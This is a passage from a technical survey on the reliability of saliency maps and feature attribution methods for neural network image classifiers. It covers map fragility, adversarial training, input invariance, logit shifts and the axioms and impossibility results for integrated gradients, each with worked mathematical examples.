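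Ghorbani and colleagues use a medical example to explain why a correct derivative may still be of little use. A network classifies a tissue image as malignant, and the map marks one region, which the doctor examines or selects for a biopsy. For a second image that looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, the map marks a different region. The doctor needs to know which tissue the diagnosis depends on, so it doesn't help her that each map correctly describes the effect of invisible changes. Someone who supplies the images could also use such a change to draw attention away from a region.

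When the output is the maximum of x₁ and x₂, lowering x₁ by 0.5 from the point (1.01, 1) lowers the output by only 0.01, because x₂ is then the larger input. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a drop of 0.5, which is wrong because the gradient is accurate only for decreases in x₁ of up to 0.01. It would be more useful to tell a user that either input is enough to keep the output near 1. Covering a tumour is a large change to an image, so a map that is valid only for tiny changes may not predict its effect.

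Fragility is therefore evidence of how widely a map's scores apply. If a region keeps its high score across many slightly altered copies of an image, the score holds for more than that exact image. It could still be wrong about larger changes, so researchers have to make those changes to test it.

### Training networks to have steadier maps

If the network is the source of the fragility, changing how it learns should help. The usual technique is adversarial training, in which a program looks at each step for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the changed image. This training is meant to stop such changes from altering the network's predictions, but researchers noticed that it also gives clearer gradient maps.

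Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this for a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x. The smallest change that flips its decision has length

|w·x| / ‖w‖.

This distance also measures how well the gradient w lines up with the image. For x = (3, 4), a classifier with w = (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the image, and flipping its decision takes a change of length 5. With w = (1, 0), it takes a change of only 3. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness as they trained ResNet50 with a growing penalty on its gradients. But within one network, they found no visible correlation between the robustness and alignment of individual images. They warn against equating alignment with interpretability, and the randomization results support this warning, since guided backpropagation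 maps resemble the image most closely when the weights are random.

Adversarial training also makes maps sparser, meaning that a few pixels have most of the total score. For a small limit ε on the change to each pixel, the greatest possible increase in the error L is about

ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

because each pixel can move in its own worst direction. As Gong and colleagues point out, adversarial training thus approximates ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. Among gradients of length 1, (1, 0) has a penalty of 1 and (0.71, 0.71) has a penalty of about 1.41, so training favours the one that relies on a single pixel.

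Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for nonlinear networks. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects a classifier that, among those with the lowest error, minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of complexity. The proof covers two classes, networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even a small ε made the gradients sparser with little loss of accuracy. Sparsity did not increase when they limited the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. A map's sparsity therefore partly reflects which changes the network was trained to withstand.

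A sparser map is not necessarily more faithful. When Gong and colleagues tested a weak version of the training on ImageNette, a sparsity index rose from 46.5 to 56.7 percent and accuracy rose from 89.0 to 90.5 percent. A version ten times stronger raised the index to 65.5 percent but lowered accuracy to 78.9 percent. They also measured whether high-scoring pixels carried more information about the class than low-scoring ones. That score rose from 1.81 to 2.95 with the weak version but only to 1.97 with the strong one.

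In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found another drawback of adversarial training. It made maps steadier under noise added to the image, but less steady relative to the change in the network's logits. To counter this, they added a block that blurs the activations of an early layer. The table gives their results for the plain gradient map; higher instability is worse.

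| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Instability relative to logits, Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability relative to logits, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability relative to logits, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
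| Trust in the classification, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Blurring recovered some of the lost stability but never all of it. The trust ratings come from 65 graduate students who looked at maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The maps led them to trust the two adversarially trained networks more, although these networks were about ten percentage points less accurate. The ratings show that the maps were more plausible, but the evidence that they were more faithful is weaker. When Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured the loss of accuracy, the plain gradient maps of adversarially trained networks did about as well as those of ordinary networks, or slightly better.

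Clearer maps may in turn make a network more robust. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to match clear target maps, and the networks' predictions became more robust. However, the targets came from an adversarially trained network, so they may have passed on some of its robustness. Smoothing the targets with SmoothGrad improved the results further, which the researchers take as a sign that the clarity of the maps contributed.

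### Guarantees and vision transformers

Experiments can show that a map withstood the changes that someone tried, but not that it will withstand all others. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a guarantee for individual pixels. They compute maps for many noisy copies of an image and record whether each pixel is among the top K percent. If it falls on the same side of that line in more than a share τ of the copies, they certify it as important or unimportant. Otherwise they leave it undecided. With high statistical confidence, the certified label then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

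R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

This radius can be small. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, for example, R is about 0.17, whereas shifting every number in an ImageNet photograph by one brightness level is a change of length 1.5. The guarantee also applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original map.

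Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. LRP and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, offered the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. The localisation test places images of different classes in a grid and checks whether the scores fall on the image of the right class. This test matters because a map that ignores the class would be easy to certify as robust.

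A method that is stable on convolutional networks may not be stable on transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks and recorded the largest change in each map under small disturbances. Grad-CAM and its refinement Grad-CAM++ had limited robustness on transformers whose attention spans the whole image. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, gave consistently stable maps but located objects poorly. Its formula does not contain the class score, so it gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

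*DAVE* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the structure of transformers. A transformer layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. In one dimension, such a layer computes a(x)·x, whose derivative is a(x) + a′(x)·x. The method keeps the term corresponding to a(x), discards the one corresponding to a′(x)·x, and averages the result over altered inputs. This makes the maps steadier, but they no longer show how the output responds to a small change in a pixel, because the discarded term is part of that response.

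Training can also make transformers' maps more stable. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports on two transformers trained to keep their maps consistent when an image changes geometrically. Their maps became much more stable when the image was mirrored, though their accuracy fell slightly. The training used maps from a search-based method, and the improvement in locating objects carried over only partly to gradient-based maps.

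## Can two models that predict alike have different maps?

Two models can give the same answer for every picture and still have different saliency maps. This happens with several popular methods, and sometimes even with plain gradient maps.

### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, began with a harmless change of encoding. One program may store black as 0 and white as 1, while another stores black as −1 and white as 0. The second encoding is the first plus a constant, and a network can absorb that constant in its first layer. Suppose a unit computes w·x + b and every input moves by m. Replacing b with b − w·m leaves the result unchanged:

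w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

All later layers then receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks agree on every picture.

A linear model with weights w = (2, −1) and no bias outputs 1 at x = (1, 1). If every input is shifted by (−1, −1), this one becomes (0, 0), and a second model with the same weights and a bias of 1 still outputs 1. The plain gradient is (2, −1) in both models because the bias does not affect it, but gradient times input changes from (2, −1) to (0, 0).

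Kindermans and colleagues use the term "input invariance" for the requirement that a map ignore such changes. To test it, they trained an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and made a second network by changing only the first-layer biases. Both had 98.3 percent accuracy. They also tried an uneven shift, which added a checkerboard pattern to every image.

| Method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | Checkerboard added |
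|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| PatternAttribution | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Unchanged | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changed | Changed |
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed |
| LRP | Changed | Changed |

SmoothGrad got the same pass or fail result as the method it averaged. A shift designed for the purpose made a hand-drawn cat appear in several methods' maps of a handwritten digit.

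Guided backpropagation passes the input invariance test because it uses only the weights and which units were on, and the shift changes neither. But it ignores the higher layers in the weight randomization test, so passing the input invariance test is poor evidence that a map explains a decision.

### Should the reference point move with the data?

Gradient times input implicitly compares each pixel with zero, which means black in the first MNIST encoding and white in the second. The two maps therefore compare the digit with different images, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

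Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objected that the test moves the black baseline with the data but leaves the zero baseline in place. The black baseline moves because it is the lowest pixel value in the data. When Tan moved the zero baseline by the same constant, the integrated gradients map stayed the same. In the two-input example, the moved baseline is (−1, −1), and integrated gradients gives (2, −1), as it did before the shift.

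*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states the general principle of affine scale invariance, which is that a feature's zero point and units should not affect its score. For example, a temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, provided that the input, the baseline and the model are all converted. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that this invariance holds for a family of methods that add up gradients along a path, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) includes it among the properties of integrated gradients. Shifting the zero point doesn't change the score because the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so does the gradient at each corresponding point on the line between them.

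This reasoning also holds when each pixel shifts by a different amount. The black baseline failed the checkerboard test because it stayed uniform while the shift turned the original black image into a checkerboard. Tan reports that uneven shifts changed the map even when the baseline shifted too. The proof shows that this cannot happen if the biases and the baseline both follow the shift exactly, so the discrepancy probably comes from the experiment.

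The reply answers the objection to integrated gradients, but gradient times input and the tested version of LRP have no adjustable baseline. They always compare the input with zero, so their maps depend on a preprocessing choice that has no effect on the predictions. Integrated gradients makes the baseline explicit, but someone still has to choose it, and the model's predictions do not determine which one to use. Kindermans and colleagues point out that normalising the data would cancel the shifts they tried, but do not consider this a systematic solution. They also warn that a misleading reference point is harder to notice in audio or text, where people can't easily check the result by eye.

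### Adding the same function to every logit

The plain gradient is unaffected by a constant shift, but Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a different way to change it without changing any prediction. Let fᵢ be the logit of class i, and add the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit. Then

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

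∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

The factor exp(g) cancels in the first line, so every class keeps its probability for every input. In the second line, each logit's gradient changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

The small network from the first section had two logits, s and t, with gradients (−1, 3) and (1, 3) at the input (2, 1), so x₂ appears to matter more than x₁ in both maps. Subtracting 3x₂ from both logits changes the gradients to (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The probabilities stay the same, but x₂ now appears not to matter at all.

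The difference between two logits avoids this problem because g cancels in the subtraction. The gradient of t − s is (2, 0) before and after the change. The logarithm of a probability avoids it too. Its gradient is

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ,

and adding g contributes ∇g − Σⱼ pⱼ∇g, which is zero because the probabilities add up to one.

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because it concerns only one class. But the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged.

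*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, without changing its outputs. Afterward, maps computed from logits tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of the class, while maps computed from probabilities stayed the same.

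Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when a network is confident, its probabilities saturate, and random effects of training can then dominate the gradient of the log-probability. They also show that two models can have almost equal log-probabilities but very different gradients. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 changes the log-probability by at most 0.001, but if the ripple is the sine of 10,000 times the input, it changes the derivative by as much as 10. Logit differences do not shrink as the softmax saturates, but a ripple can still distort their gradients, and the user has to choose which class to compare with.

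### Why do logit gradients look structured?

A logit's gradient can be anything, yet it often marks the object in the photograph. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier also contains an implicit model of what images look like. They treat exp(fᵢ(x)) as proportional to the probability density of image x occurring together with class i. Bayes' rule then gives the usual softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of fᵢ points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class i. Adding g changes how typical each image is overall, but not which class it most likely belongs to.

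Rearranging the formula for the log-probability separates the two parts:

∇fᵢ = ∇log pᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ.

The sum is the same for every class. For the predicted class in the small network, the equation is (1, 3) ≈ (0.036, 0) + (0.964, 3). Almost the whole map comes from the shared part, which does not affect the choice between classes.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that logit gradients look structured when the implicit model matches the real distribution of images. They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained with an extra objective that improved the match, one with an objective that worsened it, and one with a penalty on gradient size. To check the match, they started from random inputs, changed them to raise the logit of a chosen class, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised that class.

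| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Improved match | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Worsened match | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced each image's lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average value and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy held up best for the two networks with the clearest maps, the one with the improved match and the one with the gradient penalty. It held up worst for the network with the worsened match.

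The results support a link between the implicit model and the maps, but smaller and steadier gradients may account for much of the improvement. The gradient penalty gave the most recognisable images without any training to match the data. The ordinary network assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, which is hard to reconcile with a good match between its implicit model and the data. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce such a match.

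Another of their results raises doubts about the pixel test. Maps from the networks with the improved match and the gradient penalty were better than the ordinary network's own map at finding pixels that the ordinary network did not need. A map may therefore score highly simply because it locates the object well, even if it comes from a different network.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers. They also warn against tests that cover pixels and record the change in a logit, because g, the shared part of the logits, can change along with the image. They recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead. The plain gradient passes the weight randomization test, but that does not resolve their objection. The shared part also depends on the weights, so randomizing them can change the map even if the map shows little about the choice between classes.

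### Directions the data do not cover

Predictions on real data do not determine even the gradient of a log-probability. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every example the model receives. The functions 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then give the same outputs, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), because the data determine only how the output changes when both inputs change by the same amount.

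Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, argue that this is the usual situation for images. Pixels vary together, so real images vary along far fewer directions than there are pixels. Training determines the gradient along those directions and leaves it unconstrained along the rest. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 90 percent of the variation and 216 account for 95 percent. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels, the figures are 86 and 153.

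Melamed and colleagues also worked out what the gradient contains in the remaining directions. In a two-layer ReLU network, each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of training inputs. If the inputs have no component along some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. For example, if a pixel is 0 in every training image, the weights attached to it never change, but the plain gradient map still gives that pixel a score.

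They proved that, with high probability, the part of the gradient outside the data's directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md)),

where k of the m hidden units are on and ℓ of the d input directions contain no data. If half the units are on and 90 percent of the directions are empty, this is about 0.47. The proof assumes that only the first layer learns and that the empty directions are completely empty, whereas in real photographs they contain a little variation. Smaller starting weights reduce the leftover gradient, and so does a penalty on large weights, which shrinks them in every direction.

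Retraining a network can change its saliency maps, even when its predictions stay mostly the same. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, changing only the random seed or a single training example. On Fashion MNIST, networks with different seeds all agreed on about 94 percent of the test images, but their plain gradient maps for the same image had an average SSIM of 0.25, compared with 0.50 for maps of different images from one network. This may be partly because every image given to one network passes through the same random weights left over from initialization. On images of colon tissue, maps of the same image from different networks were more alike, with an average SSIM of 0.82, compared with 0.18 for maps of different images.

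Averaging the maps of several networks made them more consistent. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) likewise compares the gradients of single ResNet18 networks with an average over 50 of them. But an average describes the group, so it may be inaccurate for the one network in use.

Two models that predict alike can also have different maps that are both correct. The functions 2x₁ and 2x₂ agree on all the data, where x₁ = x₂, but changing only x₁ affects only the first function, and their gradients show this accurately. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of a map that lies along the directions in which the data vary, which made maps harder to manipulate in their experiments. In the example, this turns both gradients into (1, 1). The result correctly describes how the output varies across real inputs but no longer shows which of the two inputs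 the function uses.

### What an audit can learn from a map

A model's maps can be changed while its predictions stay almost the same, which matters most when the model's owner has a reason to mislead. Researchers, including Anders and colleagues, have altered models in this way to hide which features the models use. A bank could therefore present reassuring maps for a model that discriminates against some applicants, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the deception.

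*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications and concludes that explanations computed after training are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same criteria to different groups. Most of its evidence concerns SHAP and LIME, which explain a model by observing its outputs for many inputs, but the altered models show that gradient maps cannot certify this either.

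A map can still suggest what to investigate. If it gives a high score to an applicant's gender, an auditor can change the recorded gender in test cases and see whether the decisions change, but a low score doesn't justify skipping that test.

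## What do the axioms of integrated gradients guarantee?

The case for integrated gradients is mainly mathematical. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) say they could not think of an experiment that would isolate the errors of an attribution method. If changing the highest-scoring pixels lowers the class score, it may be because the network has never seen such an unnatural image. If a map gives high scores to the background, the network may really be using the background. They therefore listed axioms that a good method should satisfy and looked for a method that satisfies them.

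### Deriving the formula

The one-input model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) increases until x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero and doesn't reflect the earlier increase. Integrated gradients captures that increase by integrating the gradient from a baseline x′ to the input x.

For a function F with several inputs, the straight line between the two points is γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. Each input changes along it at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so the chain rule gives

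dF(γ(α))/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of the left side from 0 to 1 is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term divides this difference among the inputs, and the share of input i is its integrated gradient:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The derivation also proves completeness, the property that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average of 1/2 times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

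For a linear model F(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so integrated gradients gives feature i a score of wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), where x′ is the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues give half this value because they include an extra factor of α in the integral. With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and a zero baseline, the correct scores are 2 and −1, which sum to the change in output, 1, as completeness requires. The scores from the printed formula sum to 0.5. This error doesn't affect Adebayo and colleagues' comparisons of maps, because they rescaled every map first.

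### Computing it and checking the total

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend adding up the scores, comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′), and increasing m if the two disagree. In the one-input example, ten steps give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98, if the program treats the derivative of a ReLU at zero as zero. But a correct total doesn't prove that each score is correct, because errors in different pixels can cancel.

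Completeness also gives meaning to the sum of scores over a group of features. In one molecule that a network classified as active against a biological target, for example, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 percent of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3 percent.

### What each axiom requires

In the table, Aᵢ(F) is the score of feature i for the function F, with the input x and baseline x′ fixed.

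| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets a nonzero score | If xⱼ = xⱼ′ for all j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(F) ≠ 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | If F(z) = G(z) for all z, then Aᵢ(F) = Aᵢ(G) |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in the output | Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′) |
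| Linearity | The scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores | Aᵢ(aF + bG) = aAᵢ(F) + bAᵢ(G) |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero | If ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then Aᵢ(F) = 0 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores | If swapping i and j never changes F, xᵢ = xⱼ and xᵢ′ = xⱼ′, then Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F) |

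In the one-input example, the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all give zero, so they violate sensitivity. Integrated gradients satisfies it because a feature that equals its baseline scores zero, so the one feature that differs gets the whole change in output. Linearity and the dummy axiom follow from the rules for derivatives.

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. For example, these two networks have the same output for every input:

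ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At the input (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the usual version of DeepLIFT gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the derivatives of the overall function. Sundararajan and colleagues want networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, because two training runs could reach that function with different weights.

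ReLU networks have no derivative at their kinks, so the proof of completeness needs some care. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that a continuous function only needs a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough, because Cantor's staircase is continuous and rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for functions that have a bounded rate of change and a derivative at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

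The function max(x₁, x₂) fails this last condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two inputs are always equal. Integrated gradients is undefined there, but software still returns an answer. If a ReLU's derivative at zero counts as zero, writing the function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives scores of (0, 1), and writing it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives (1, 0). Both pairs add up to the correct total, so the usual check does not detect the problem, but the scores violate symmetry and depend on the implementation. Such ties can occur in a uniformly coloured patch of a photograph, where a filter gives the same output at neighbouring positions all along the line from a black baseline.

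None of the axioms requires attributions to be stable under small input changes. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients for max(x₁, x₂) gives (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01). A change of 0.01 in each input moves the entire attribution from x₁ to x₂, as it does for the plain gradient.

### Is it the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms single out integrated gradients. Their argument concerns path methods, which replace the straight line with any curve γ from the baseline to the input:

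Aᵢ(F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα.

Two claims in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" are false as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. The second is that integrated gradients, which uses a straight-line path, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, which Eric Friedman published in 2004. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) observe that this theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more and that nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as an input rises, so its scores must be allowed to be negative. Without Friedman's restrictions, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, and they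 can produce scores that no average over forward-moving paths can.

The function x₁x₂ shows the difference. Suppose a curve goes once around the unit square from (0, 0), through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and then continues from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Input x₁ scores −1 and x₂ scores 2. The scores correctly sum to 1, the change in output, but x₁ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output within the square.

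To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. They show that, for smooth models, a method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of path methods whose curves never double back. To prove this, they add a steep linear function to the model so that its output never falls, apply Friedman's theorem, and then subtract the linear function. They extend the result to ReLU networks, provided that the curves do not run along the network's kinks.

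The claim about symmetry fails for a different reason, which is that the axiom doesn't apply when two features have different values or different baselines. It does rule out some curves. On x₁x₂, the curve x₂ = x₁² from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3, whereas the straight line gives 1/2 each. Symmetry excludes this curve because both features start at 0 and end at 1. Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that uses a straight line whenever symmetry applies and a curve otherwise. They call their rule artificial and still recommend the straight line as the simplest choice.

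Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring affine scale invariance, which means that a feature's units and zero point don't affect its score. If every feature differs from its baseline, rescaling can turn the baseline into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1, …, 1), where symmetry requires a straight path. Because rescaling must not change the scores, the path must also be straight in the original units. With this added condition, integrated gradients is the only symmetry-preserving method that uses a single forward-moving path.

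Requiring a single path excludes the Shapley value, a serious alternative that switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They object on practical grounds that the Shapley value requires far more computation and evaluates combinations of input and baseline that may look nothing like the training data.

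Other axioms can separate the two methods without mentioning paths, but they also express a preference. One of them, proportionality, requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the model depends only on the sum of its inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models. In the version they published in 2025, they say a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the original claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every function, while proposing a curved path.

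### A score of zero where the slope is one

Even if the axioms did single out one method, its scores could still mislead. The function f(x) = x² − x has the derivative 2x − 1, so its slope at x = 1 is 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives

(1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ (2α − 1) dα = 0.

The function falls to −1/4 at x = 1/2 and then returns to zero, so the negative and positive slopes cancel. Any complete method must also give x a score of zero, because f(1) = f(0) and x is the only feature. A small increase in x from 1 still raises the output, so the zero score does not mean that x has no effect.

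*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the sign of a complete and linear method's score can often disagree with the sign of the slope. Its example uses the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The baseline is a set of reference inputs for which the average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1. The two signs then disagree in 25 to 50 percent of cases.

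### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how a model behaves when one feature changes slightly. The user must choose between two possibilities, such as a rising output and a falling one. Let p be the user's lowest probability of answering correctly for any model whose output rises in the specified way, and q the lowest probability for any model whose output falls in the specified way. Tossing a coin gives p + q = 1. For every complete and linear method, and every way of interpreting its scores, the theorem states that

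p + q ≤ 1.

The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range that interests the user. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour in that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which sufficiently large ReLU networks can do.

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose that x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls between 0.9 and 1.1. One model equals x + 1 in this range, and another equals 3 − x, so both output 2 at x = 1. If a straight line connects each model to an output of 0 at the baseline, completeness gives x a score of 2 in both models, and the user cannot tell from the score whether the output rises or falls. With a different output at the baseline, either model could give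 x any other score. The example also holds for more inputs if the model ignores the added features, because linearity leaves the score of x unchanged.

The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, but not the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output responds to a feature over a small enough range, while complete and linear methods can still fail. The scores from complete and linear methods also depend on how the model behaves near the baseline, far from the input.

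The theorem describes the worst case over all models in a class, so it does not prove that scores are useless for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested such networks by training ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They checked whether the scores could predict which direction would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to.

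Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The tabular results are stronger evidence against integrated gradients because other methods succeeded on the same tasks. On images, the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten at a time, so the image results are weak evidence about whether a map can identify an important region.

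Their way out is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, a user can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. Suppose that the range has length δ, a change of at least ε counts as important, and the output can never change faster than L times the change in the feature. The test never raises a false alarm, and n queries detect an important feature with probability

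1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of about 92 percent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when features have to vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent for ten pixels would take roughly 20,000 queries. This method guarantees an answer, but it is too slow for a whole photograph.

### Does integrated gradients answer a different question?

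A defender can reply that integrated gradients is meant to compare the input with a baseline, not to measure local sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the baseline because people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence. On this view, zero is the right score for x² − x when x moves from 0 to 1, because the output is the same at both points. The plain gradient is equally correct, as a measure of local sensitivity, when it gives zero for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, since small changes there have no effect.

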